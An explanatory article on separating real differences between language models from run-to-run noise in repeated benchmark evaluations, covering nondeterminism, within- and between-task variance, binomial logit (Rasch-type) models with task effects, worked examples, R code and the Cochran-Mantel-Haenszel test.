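# Separating real differences from sampling noise in repeated language model evaluations: binomial logit models with model and task effects

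## Why does the same model score differently when a test is repeated?

A language model evaluation usually reports the percentage of a fixed set of tasks, such as programming problems or research questions, that a model completes. Companies and researchers use these percentages to choose between models, prompts and agent programs. But a model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so the percentage changes when somebody repeats the test, even if the model is the same. Some evaluators therefore run every task several times and count the passes. The binomial logit model is a regression for these counts that estimates the strength of each model and the difficulty of each task together, and gives a margin of error for the differences between models.

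Differences between models are often small. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents on web applications, the grades of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 differed by 0.001, while each model's grade varied by about 0.025 over three repeats of the full test.

### Runs, counts and margins of error

A run is one attempt by one model at one task, which a grader marks pass or fail. A cell is all the runs that share a model, a task and a condition. The condition covers anything else the experimenter varies on purpose, such as the prompt or the harness (the program that gives the model tools and carries out its actions). The number of passes in a cell is its success count. For example, if a model attempts one bug fix ten times under one prompt and passes six times, the cell has ten runs and a success count of six. A sweep is one run at every task in a benchmark, though many papers also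 call this a run.

Suppose a model passes a given task with probability $p$ on every run, and one run has no influence on the next. The success count $k$ in $n$ runs then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $n = 10$, the most likely count is six passes, but it occurs only 25% of the time. In a third of such experiments, the count is at most four or at least eight.

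The standard deviation of the observed pass rate $k/n$ around $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, called the standard error. Since $p$ is unknown, the observed rate is used in its place. For 60 passes in 100 runs, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/100} = 0.049$, or about 5 percentage points. Halving the standard error requires four times as many runs.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this form for language model evaluations. For 60 passes in 100 runs, the interval is 50.4% to 69.6%. If many people repeated the experiment and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true $p$. The formula is an approximation and fails for small or extreme counts; ten passes in ten runs, for example, would give a standard error of zero.

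If a second model passes the same task 50 times in 100, the gap is 10 points. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 7 points. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z-score of 1.43. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two models had the same true pass rate. Here it is 0.15, well above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The models could still differ, since the 95% interval for the gap runs from −4 to +24 points.

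### Where the variation comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it uses those probabilities to pick one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so the output should repeat exactly.

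Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee the same results when a test is repeated. *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark for web development, compares a coding agent working alone with the same agent helped by a simulated user, who steps in only after the first attempt has failed. The set-up for first attempts is therefore identical, but at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks passed in one arrangement and failed in the other.

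Rounding causes this. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the sum of three numbers can depend on which two are added first. The error is tiny, but it can decide between two tokens that are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a case in which one computation gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. They ran four models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of graphics chip, chip count and batch size (the number of requests processed together). In the common 16-bit format BF16, one small reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 points across the twelve combinations. In the more precise 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. The contest has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score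 by 3.3 points. On a 500-problem test, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was about 1 point.

Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in the order of addition between requests to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) disputes this explanation, arguing that the computations repeat exactly when the machine receives exactly the same batch. Instead, the order of addition changes with the batch size, which depends on the load from other users' requests. The company's engineers sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer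 affected the results, all 1,000 answers agreed, but a test load took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Evaluators who use a model through a company's API cannot make that fix, and according to *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, some reasoning models do not accept temperature 0 at all. Rounding also affects some tokens more than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the noise in token probabilities and found it significant for probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, and negligible near 0 or 1. A short answer may contain no tokens in that middle range, but an agent's run, with thousands of tokens and dozens of tool calls, will almost certainly contain some.

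The first difference between two runs matters less than its effect on the rest of the run. Each token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so runs that diverge seldom converge again. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traced this in coding agents. For one model, the median pair of runs diverged at token 5 under normal sampling and at token 56 at temperature 0, both very near the start. In one example, an agent had to add a method to the web framework Django. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, also reports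 that results vary most on tasks that span several applications, where there are more decisions at which runs can diverge.

Some variation comes from outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists rate limits, slow or unstable web services, timeouts, retries and lenient answer-matching. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, between the machine set-ups with the most and least computing resources. An evaluator who records the machine set-up can treat it as a condition, but unrecorded changes become part of the unexplained variation between runs.

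All this variation can exceed the differences being compared, even on a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, 52 times for each of six pairings of agent and model, and scored the predictions on a continuous scale. The typical standard deviation among identical runs was 0.0107, while the spread between the six averages was 0.0095. When two pairings were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

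### Sixty thousand runs on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest of these measurements of pass and fail results. They used SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real software issues from GitHub and uses automated tests to decide whether an agent has resolved each one. They tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B further trained for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two harnesses, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, at both the recommended temperature and temperature 0. They tested each of the twelve resulting configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs.

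Within each configuration, the best of the ten sweeps scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, for instance, averaged 34.4%, but its scores ranged from 31.6% to 37.0%. Most papers run a single sweep, which could have produced either figure. The standard deviations between sweeps ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the researchers use them to tabulate how many sweeps a comparison needs.

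Setting the temperature to 0 did not lower the standard deviation in any of the six pairings of model and harness, and in four it rose. The rises may be chance, because ten sweeps estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value. The averages sometimes changed a great deal. DeepSWE-preview dropped from 31.4% to 20.4% on nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% on R2E-Gym, so for this model a test at temperature 0 measures a different and weaker system.

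### Variation between tasks and within tasks

If every task were equally hard for DeepSWE-preview, a sweep would be 500 draws with $p = 0.344$, and the binomial formula would give a standard deviation between sweeps of $\sqrt{0.344 \times 0.656/500}$, or 2.1 points. The observed standard deviation is lower, at 1.5 points, because the tasks differ in difficulty.

Let $p_t$ be the model's success probability on task $t$, and let $p$ be the average of $p_t$ over all tasks. Pick a task at random and run it once. The outcome is a pass with probability $p$, so its variance is $p(1-p)$. On one particular task the variance is $p_t(1-p_t)$, and its average over tasks is

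$$\text{mean of } p_t(1-p_t) = p - \text{mean of } p_t^2$$

The success probabilities also differ among themselves, with variance

$$\text{variance of } p_t = \text{mean of } p_t^2 - p^2$$

Adding the two lines cancels the mean of $p_t^2$ and leaves

$$p(1-p) = \text{mean of } p_t(1-p_t) + \text{variance of } p_t$$

The first term on the right is the variance within tasks, which is due to chance on a given task, and the second is the variance between tasks. For two tasks with $p_t = 0.9$ and $p_t = 0.1$, the pooled rate is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.09 is within tasks and 0.16 is between them.

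Repeating a benchmark reuses the same tasks, so only within-task variance makes scores differ between sweeps. The variance of a sweep's score is the within-task variance divided by the number of tasks, provided that runs do not fail together, as they might during an outage. For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, a standard deviation of 0.015 across sweeps of 500 tasks implies a within-task variance of $500 \times 0.015^2 = 0.113$. The total variance is $0.344 \times 0.656 = 0.226$, so about half of it is between tasks.

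The same calculation for all twelve configurations, from the means and standard deviations of Bjarnason and colleagues, gives this:

| Model | Harness | Temperature | Mean score (%) | Observed SD (points) | SD if all tasks were equally hard | Share of variance within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 | 0.7 | 1.66 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0 | 16.4 | 1.2 | 1.66 | 0.53 |
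| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 | 1.4 | 1.91 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 1.86 | 0.93 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 | 1.0 | 2.08 | 0.23 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 0 | 20.4 | 1.0 | 1.80 | 0.31 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 | 1.5 | 2.12 | 0.50 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 0 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 1.76 | 0.73 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 | 1.1 | 2.15 | 0.26 |
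| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0 | 63.8 | 1.6 | 2.15 | 0.55 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 | 1.5 | 2.13 | 0.50 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0 | 35.4 | 1.7 | 2.14 | 0.63 |

Every observed standard deviation falls below the equal-difficulty figure, and the shares in the last column average 0.49. Individual shares are rough because squaring a standard deviation roughly doubles its relative error. Task-by-task results are stronger evidence that tasks differ in difficulty. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five runs and 15.5% in all five. If every task had the same success probability of 0.344, those figures would be 88% and 0.5%.

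A share near one half also agrees with *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, in which Wang (2025) found that a U-shaped Beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$ describes the spread of success probabilities well across many benchmarks. The variance of this distribution is exactly $p(1-p)/2$, half of the total variance $p(1-p)$. But the split depends on the model and the tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues ran each question in two sets of research questions up to 64 times and computed the share of variance between tasks, called the intraclass correlation. On the GAIA benchmark it ranged from 0.30, for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, to 0.77, for GPT-5 on easier ones.

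Two models with almost the same pass rate can differ in how much their results vary between runs. In *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 100 programming problems. With the more detailed of two prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 52.8% of its runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash 53.8%, but Gemini's variance within tasks was twice as large. A single model's variation may also be limited to some of the tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a coding-agent test of 32 scenarios that was repeated five times. Fifteen scenarios passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

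The split also matters for the advice to lower the temperature for steadier scores, which Miller argues against with an example. If the success probabilities of true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance is 1/6 within tasks and 1/12 between them. At temperature 0 each probability becomes 0 or 1, so the variance within tasks vanishes and the variance between them triples to 1/4. This makes more runs less useful, because they average out only the variance within tasks. The example assumes one-token answers and perfectly repeatable computation. In the long agent runs of Bjarnason and colleagues, some variance within tasks remained even at temperature 0.

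### Why the task label matters

If an analyst pools the 5,000 runs of DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, ten on each of 500 tasks, and ignores which task each run came from, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.67 points for the average. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend this formula, but Miller warns against it because several answers to one question are not independent draws from the population of questions. Here the formula's result is too large for the average on these same 500 tasks, which has a standard error of 0.47 points because difficulty does not vary when the tasks stay fixed. It is too small for the average on a fresh set of 500 similar tasks, where the standard error is about 1.6 points, because ten runs of one task reveal little about other tasks.

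Keeping only the ten sweep totals would avoid the first error but waste most of the information about noise. Wang simulated five runs of 100 questions, all with a success probability of one half, and estimated the variance between sweeps from the five totals and, separately, from the results of each question. The estimate from the totals was about 500 times as variable. Even two runs per task are informative if their results are kept separate. The two results differ with probability $2p_t(1-p_t)$, which is twice the within-task variance, so the 11.5% flip rate in *WatchPoint* implies a within-task variance of about 0.06.

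The largest gain in precision comes from comparing two models task by task on the same tasks. A hard task lowers both scores, so this comparison removes the shared difficulty from the difference. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them. With one run per problem, two models must differ by 11 points to reach a p-value of 0.05 if their results are not matched by problem, and by 8 points if they are. Matching the results and averaging over many runs lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

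## How does a binomial logit model with model and task effects work?

To compare two models task by task, an evaluator has to combine the gap on an easy task with the gap on a hard one. Suppose that models A and B each attempt one easy task and one hard task 20 times, with these success counts:

| Task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Hard | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
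| Both | 24 of 40 (60%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |

A is ahead on both tasks, and by 12.5 points overall. The binomial logit model combines the two gaps into one estimate of A's advantage, with a p-value of about 0.16, so this result is compatible with chance.

### The equation

Let $y_{mt}$ be the success count of model $m$ in its $n_{mt}$ runs at task $t$, and let $p_{mt}$ be its probability of success on each of those runs. The model has two parts:

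$$y_{mt} \sim \text{Binomial}(n_{mt},\, p_{mt})$$

$$\log\frac{p_{mt}}{1-p_{mt}} = a_t + b_m$$

The first line is the binomial distribution, with a separate success probability for each cell. The second line connects the cells. The ratio $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of success, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds or logit, written $\text{logit}(p)$, is the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 1.39 in this example. The task effect $a_t$ is higher for easier tasks, and the model effect $b_m$ is higher for stronger models.

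Adding 1 to every $a_t$ and subtracting 1 from every $b_m$ would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the data cannot determine unique values for them. Analysts usually choose one model as the reference and set its effect to zero. With B as the reference, $a_t$ is B's log-odds on task $t$, and $b_A$ is A's log-odds minus B's on the same task. A comparison of $M$ models on $T$ tasks then has $M+T-1$ parameters, which is three in the example.

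Subtracting B's equation from A's on the same task removes the task effect:

$$\text{logit}(p_{At}) - \text{logit}(p_{Bt}) = b_A$$

Raising $e$ to the power $b_A$ gives the odds ratio, which is A's odds of success divided by B's. The equation assumes that this ratio is the same on every task. A statistical model with this property is called additive, but real language models can violate the assumption by being good at different tasks. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge in language models, compares languages in a way that also makes question difficulty cancel. Each question is equally difficult in every translation, so the difference in a model's log-odds between two languages does not depend on how hard the question is.

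If the experiment also varies a condition, such as the prompt, the equation gains a term $c_k$ for condition $k$, again with one level as the reference:

$$\text{logit}(p_{mtk}) = a_t + b_m + c_k$$

*Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test for models that call tools, uses a regression of this kind with an effect for each of 27 models. The odds of a violation were 11.47 times as high under a neutral prompt as under an ethical one, so $c$ was $\log 11.47 = 2.44$. The regression has terms for broad scenario categories but not for individual scenarios, so it adjusts for difficulty less closely than a full set of task effects would.

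A numerical variable can enter the equation in the same way. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026), a coding agent was instructed to put a marker comment in every function it wrote. Each further function in a session multiplied the odds of compliance by 0.944. At a constant rate, the odds would halve after twelve functions, but McMillan found the actual decline uneven.

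### Why the equation uses log-odds

A simpler equation would add the effects on the probability scale, $p_{mt} = a_t + b_m$. Statisticians call this a linear probability model. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), which measures how language models cope with growing numbers of instructions, gives the standard objection that a probability must stay between 0 and 1 while a sum can leave that range. In the running example, the linear model puts A's advantage at 12.5 points on every task. If B passed a third task 95% of the time, the linear model would predict 107.5% for A. Log-odds can take any value, and converting them back always gives a probability between 0 and 1:

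$$p = \frac{e^{a_t+b_m}}{1+e^{a_t+b_m}}$$

The log-odds scale also accounts for the way gaps between probabilities tend to shrink near 0 and 1. Rodríguez, in *Logit Models for Binary Data*, gives the example of an incentive that adds 0.4 to the log-odds of some action, which raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.6 but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.97. Likewise, a better language model has more room to outperform a weaker one on a task that the weaker model passes half the time than on a task it nearly always passes.

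Some evaluators prefer the linear version because its coefficients are already in percentage points. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) includes a linear model with an effect for each model and each item. Requiring an answer in Spanish instead of English lowered the success rate by 10.8 points, and requiring one in Chinese lowered it by 11.3 points. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) has five runs on each of 15 tasks and uses a linear model as the main analysis and a logistic model as a check. When every cell has the same number of runs, the linear estimate of the gap between two models is the difference between their average pass rates, which is a reasonable summary for the tasks tested. The logit model is better for predicting individual cells or for tasks that range from very easy to very hard, and its results can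 be converted to percentage points afterwards.

### Two meanings of "fixed effect"

The $a_t$ and $b_m$ are fixed effects in the economist's sense. Each task and each model has its own parameter, and the analyst assumes nothing about how those parameters are distributed. The analyst could instead treat the task effects as random draws from a population of tasks, and this choice matters for conclusions about tasks outside the evaluation.

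In many medical and psychological papers, a fixed effect is instead a coefficient that is the same for every individual. The gap $b_A$ is fixed in this sense too, because it is the same on every task. McMillan's regression has fixed effects for the conditions but a random effect for the task, so a reader who sees "fixed effects" in a paper cannot assume that each task has its own free parameter, and can check the model formula instead. *Why I don't use the term "fixed and random effects"* (Gelman, 2005) lists five definitions in use and shows that the same effect can be fixed under some and random under others.

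### The Rasch model

Georg Rasch published the same equation in 1960 for people taking tests. Each person has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the log-odds of a correct answer are the ability minus the difficulty. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) applies the equation to language models and replaces difficulty with its negative, "easiness", so that the two terms add. The model effect $b_m$ is the ability, and the task effect $a_t$ is the easiness.

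A language model can attempt the same task repeatedly with no memory of earlier attempts, whereas a person usually answers a test question only once because memory would affect a second attempt. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) therefore combines the Rasch equation with binomial counts from repeated trials. $N$ trials in a cell provide $N$ times as much information about its success probability as one trial. Repetition also helps to distinguish an unlucky run from a task on which the equation is wrong. If a high-ability model fails an easy task once, either explanation is possible, but 20 failures in 20 runs are very unlikely to be bad luck.

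### The gap by hand

In the running example, the log-odds on each task come straight from the passes and failures:

| Task | Log-odds of A | Log-odds of B | Gap | Variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | log(18/2) = 2.20 | log(16/4) = 1.39 | 0.81 | 1/18 + 1/2 + 1/16 + 1/4 = 0.868 |
| Hard | log(6/14) = −0.85 | log(3/17) = −1.73 | 0.89 | 1/6 + 1/14 + 1/3 + 1/17 = 0.630 |

The variance of a log-odds gap is approximately the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts, so the smallest counts contribute the most. On the easy task, A's two failures account for more than half of the variance.

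The best way to average two independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. The weights are $1/0.868 = 1.15$ and $1/0.630 = 1.59$, and the combined gap is

$$\frac{1.15 \times 0.81 + 1.59 \times 0.89}{1.15 + 1.59} = 0.86$$

The standard error of the estimated log odds ratio, 0.86, is one over the square root of the total weight, $1/\sqrt{2.74} = 0.60$. The z-score is 1.42 and the p-value is 0.16. The estimated odds ratio is $e^{0.86}$, or about 2.35, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.72 to 7.7. A's odds of success could be anywhere from somewhat lower than B's to several times B's.

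If the tasks are added up first, the log-odds are 0.41 for 24 passes in 40 runs and −0.10 for 19 in 40, so the pooled gap is 0.51, smaller than the gap on either task. The gap shrinks because pooling an easy task with a hard one moves both models' pass rates towards 50%, where a change of one percentage point corresponds to a smaller change in log-odds than it does near 0% or 100%. The value 0.86 therefore describes the difference on a single task, while 0.51 describes the difference in overall pass rates on this pair of tasks. The pooled p-value is 0.26, because the pooled calculation treats the difference between the easy and the hard task as noise.

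### The likelihood and the totals

The calculation by hand works for two models and a few well-filled cells. For larger data sets, software uses maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed counts most probable. If runs are independent, the probability of all the counts is the product of the binomial probabilities of the cells. Its logarithm, leaving out a constant, is

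$$\ell = \sum_{m,t} \left[\, y_{mt} \log p_{mt} + (n_{mt} - y_{mt}) \log(1 - p_{mt}) \,\right]$$

With $\eta_{mt} = a_t + b_m$ for the log-odds, this becomes

$$\ell = \sum_{m,t} \left[\, y_{mt}\,\eta_{mt} - n_{mt} \log(1 + e^{\eta_{mt}}) \,\right]$$

The derivative of each term with respect to $\eta_{mt}$ is $y_{mt} - n_{mt}p_{mt}$, the observed count minus the expected count. A task effect $a_t$ appears in the log-odds of every model on that task, and a model effect $b_m$ appears in the log-odds of that model on every task. At the maximum all the derivatives are zero, which gives the score equations:

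$$\sum_m y_{mt} = \sum_m n_{mt}\,p_{mt} \quad \text{for each task } t$$

$$\sum_t y_{mt} = \sum_t n_{mt}\,p_{mt} \quad \text{for each model } m$$

The fitted model thus reproduces the total number of passes for each task and each model, including the reference model. If the equation contains a condition term, the total for each condition matches as well. In the example, the estimates are $a_{\text{easy}} = 1.37$, $a_{\text{hard}} = -1.71$ and $b_A = 0.855$, and the expected counts are:

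| Task | A, observed | A, fitted | B, observed | B, fitted | Total, observed and fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 | 18.05 | 16 | 15.95 | 34 |
| Hard | 6 | 5.95 | 3 | 3.05 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 24 | 19 | 19 | 43 |

The fitted counts differ from the observed ones by only 0.05, because the two gaps in log-odds were already almost equal.

The score equations depend on the data only through these totals. Two data sets with the same totals and the same numbers of runs therefore give the same estimates, even if the additive model fits one well and the other badly. If the experiment is balanced, meaning that every model has the same number of runs on each task, the model with more total passes always has the larger $b_m$, so the regression cannot change the ranking. It does estimate the size of the gap between models with task difficulty held constant, with a standard error that accounts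 for the tasks.

### How software finds the estimates

No formula gives the solution of the score equations directly, so the software improves a first guess step by step. The standard method, iteratively reweighted least squares, repeats an ordinary weighted regression. Rodríguez, in *Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, describes it as follows:

1. Add one half to the passes and to the failures in each cell, so that no count is zero, and compute the log-odds. A linear regression of these values on the model and task labels supplies the first estimates.
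2. From the current estimates, compute the log-odds $\eta$ and probability $p$ of each cell.
3. Give each cell the weight $w = n\,p(1-p)$ and the working value $z = \eta + (y - np)/w$. The working value is the current log-odds, corrected for the difference between the observed and expected counts.
4. Regress the working values on the model and task labels with these weights, and return to step 2 until the estimates stop changing.

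In the example, the estimate of $b_A$ starts at 0.755 and moves to 0.847 and then to 0.855, where it stays. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) contains pseudo-code for a slower procedure that updates each model's effect in turn and then the difficulties. Each update is proportional to the sum of observed minus expected results, divided by the sum of $p(1-p)$, so the process stops when the observed and expected totals agree. The paper estimates one difficulty per benchmark instead of one per task, and these ranged from −1.70 for MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, to 1.71 for SimpleBench.

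The weights also provide the standard errors. In matrix notation, if $X$ holds the labels as zeros and ones and $W$ holds the final weights, the variances of the estimates are the diagonal entries of $(X^{\top}WX)^{-1}$. For a comparison of two models, this reduces to

$$\text{variance of } b_A = \frac{1}{\displaystyle\sum_t \frac{w_{At}\,w_{Bt}}{w_{At}+w_{Bt}}}$$

The final weights are 1.76 for A and 3.23 for B on the easy task, and 4.18 for A and 2.59 for B on the hard one. The two tasks contribute 1.14 and 1.60 to the sum, so the standard error is $1/\sqrt{2.74} = 0.60$, as before. Since $p(1-p)$ is largest at one half, a task adds the most information when both models pass it about half the time, and very little when both almost always pass it.

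The Wald test uses the z-score of the estimate, here $0.855/0.605 = 1.41$, which gives a p-value of 0.157.

The likelihood-ratio test instead refits the data without the model effects, so that A and B have the same probability on each task. It compares the two fits by their deviance, which is twice the difference in log-likelihood between a fit that reproduces every cell exactly and the fit in question. The deviance is 2.107 without the model effects and 0.004 with them. If A and B are equal, the drop in deviance approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, for the one parameter removed. The observed drop of 2.10 gives a p-value of 0.147. With more than two models, the same method tests for any difference among them, using one degree of freedom fewer than the number of models.

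Three runs per question can easily be too few to settle a comparison like this one. Kuhn and Couch (2025), in *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, compared three models on 25 questions about the R programming language, with three runs of each question. Answers could be graded partly correct, so they used a logit model extended to ordered grades, with a random effect for each question. The odds of a better grade were 1.73 times as high for Claude 4 Sonnet as for GPT-4.1, but the 95% interval ran from 0.92 to 3.26. The likelihood-ratio test for any difference among the three models had a p-value of 0.27.

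### Counts or single runs, and the R code

An evaluator can store the example as four rows of counts or as 80 rows, one for each run, marked 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Both forms give the same estimates because a cell with $y$ passes in $n$ runs contributes $p^y(1-p)^{n-y}$ to the likelihood either way. Using counts also multiplies this by the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{y}$, which does not depend on the parameters. Langaas (2018), in *TMA4315 Generalized linear models H2018*, demonstrates this with data on 481 beetles exposed to eight doses of a poison. The dose coefficient is 34.270 with a standard error of 2.912 in both forms.

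The deviance differs between the two forms, at 372.47 for single beetles and 11.23 for the grouped counts, because it compares the model with a perfect fit to 481 separate outcomes in the first case and to eight counts in the second. Only the deviance of grouped counts, with reasonably large groups, can show whether the model fits. Storing the same runs as 80 rows does not make them more independent, so if runs fail together, the standard errors are too small in both forms.

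In R, the function `glm` fits the model. According to R Documentation's *Fitting Generalized Linear Models*, it accepts a binomial response as two columns, passes and failures:

```r
d <- data.frame(
  task  = c("easy", "easy", "hard", "hard"),
  model = factor(c("A", "B", "A", "B"), levels = c("B", "A")),
  pass  = c(18, 16, 6, 3),
  runs  = c(20, 20, 20, 20))

fit <- glm(cbind(pass, runs - pass) ~ 0 + task + model,
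           family = binomial, data = d)
summary(fit)                                  # estimates and Wald tests

no_gap <- update(fit, . ~ . - model)
anova(no_gap, fit, test = "Chisq")            # likelihood-ratio test
```

Listing B first in `levels` makes it the reference. The `0` in the formula removes the common intercept, so the output has a separate $a_t$ for each task. The row `modelA` contains $b_A$, its standard error and its p-value. Including a condition such as the prompt requires another column in the data and another term, `+ prompt`, in the formula.

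### The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test

An older test reaches nearly the same result without fitting a regression. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test compares two groups across a series of two-by-two tables, here one table of passes and failures for each task. It takes the totals in each table as given. On the easy task, 34 of the 40 runs passed. If A and B are equally good, the passes fall on A's runs and B's runs at random, so A should have 17 of them on average. With $r_A$ and $r_B$ runs for the two models, $s$ passes and $f$ failures in a table of $N$ runs, the variance of A's count is

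$$\frac{r_A\,r_B\,s\,f}{N^2(N-1)}$$

This gives $20 \times 20 \times 34 \times 6/(40^2 \times 39) = 1.31$ for the easy task. On the hard task, A should have 4.5 of the nine passes, with a variance of 1.79. A actually has 18 and 6, so the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{(18-17)+(6-4.5)}{\sqrt{1.31+1.79}} = \frac{2.5}{1.76} = 1.42$$

The p-value is 0.16. The related Mantel-Haenszel estimate of the common odds ratio multiplies A's passes by B's failures in each table, divides by the number of runs in the table and adds up the results. It then divides this sum by the corresponding sum for A's failures and B's passes:

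$$\frac{18 \times 4/40 + 6 \times 17/40}{2 \times 16/40 + 14 \times 3/40} = \frac{4.35}{1.85} = 2.35$$

This agrees with the regression. In R, the test needs one line:

```r
mantelhaen.test(array(c(18, 16, 2, 4, 6, 3, 14, 17), c(2, 2, 2)),
                correct = FALSE)
```

If the user leaves out `correct = FALSE`, R moves the observed total half a count towards the expected one, and the p-value rises to 0.26. According to R Documentation's *cmh.test*, this correction tends to overestimate the p-value. An exact calculation over all the ways to divide the 34 and nine passes between the models gives 0.25, close to the corrected figure. But exact tests on small counts are also conservative, producing false positives at less than their nominal 5% rate. The choice of method could matter for a borderline result, but none of the p-values here is near 0.05.

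The test is most useful for two models on many tasks with few runs each. Huang explains in *Association In Three-Way Tables* that a single table may hold as few as two observations, provided that the total over all tables is large. The regression is unreliable with so few runs because it estimates a separate effect for every task from very little data. With one run per model per task, the regression's estimate of the log-odds gap is exactly twice the logarithm of the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, however many tasks there are. The bias shrinks as the number of runs per task grows. However, the regression can handle any number of models at once and can include conditions.

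### When the numbers of runs are unequal

In practice, models often have different numbers of runs on different tasks. An evaluator may stop early to save money, add runs where results look uncertain, or combine results from several experiments. Suppose that A gets 20 extra runs on the hard task and B gets 20 extra runs on the easy task, and all four pass rates stay as they were:

| Task | Model A | Model B |
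|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 20 (90%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Hard | 12 of 40 (30%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Both | 30 of 60 (50%) | 35 of 60 (58%) |

A is still better on each task, but B now has the higher total, because two thirds of B's runs were on the easy task and two thirds of A's were on the hard one. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Huang illustrates it with a 1986 comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded more often than a less invasive procedure on both small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and large stones (73.0% against 68.8%). It succeeded less often overall (78.0% against 82.6%) because surgeons had used it mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat.

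Without task effects, a logit model would estimate the log-odds gap between A and B at −0.34, in favour of B. With task effects, the estimate is +0.86, as in the balanced data, because the logit model compares A with B only within each task and the proportion of easy runs no longer shifts the estimate. The standard error falls from 0.60 to 0.55 because there are 40 more runs, and the p-value is 0.12. Averaging each language model's pass rates over the two tasks with equal weight also restores the original 60% for A and 47.5% for B.

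In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) give unequal sampling as one reason to use regression models in AI evaluations. They favour a hierarchical version, in which each task's estimate also draws on data from related tasks, and argue that models without this structure tend to overstate differences. This concern is greatest when there are few runs per task. Ordinary task effects are enough to remove the reversal in the table.

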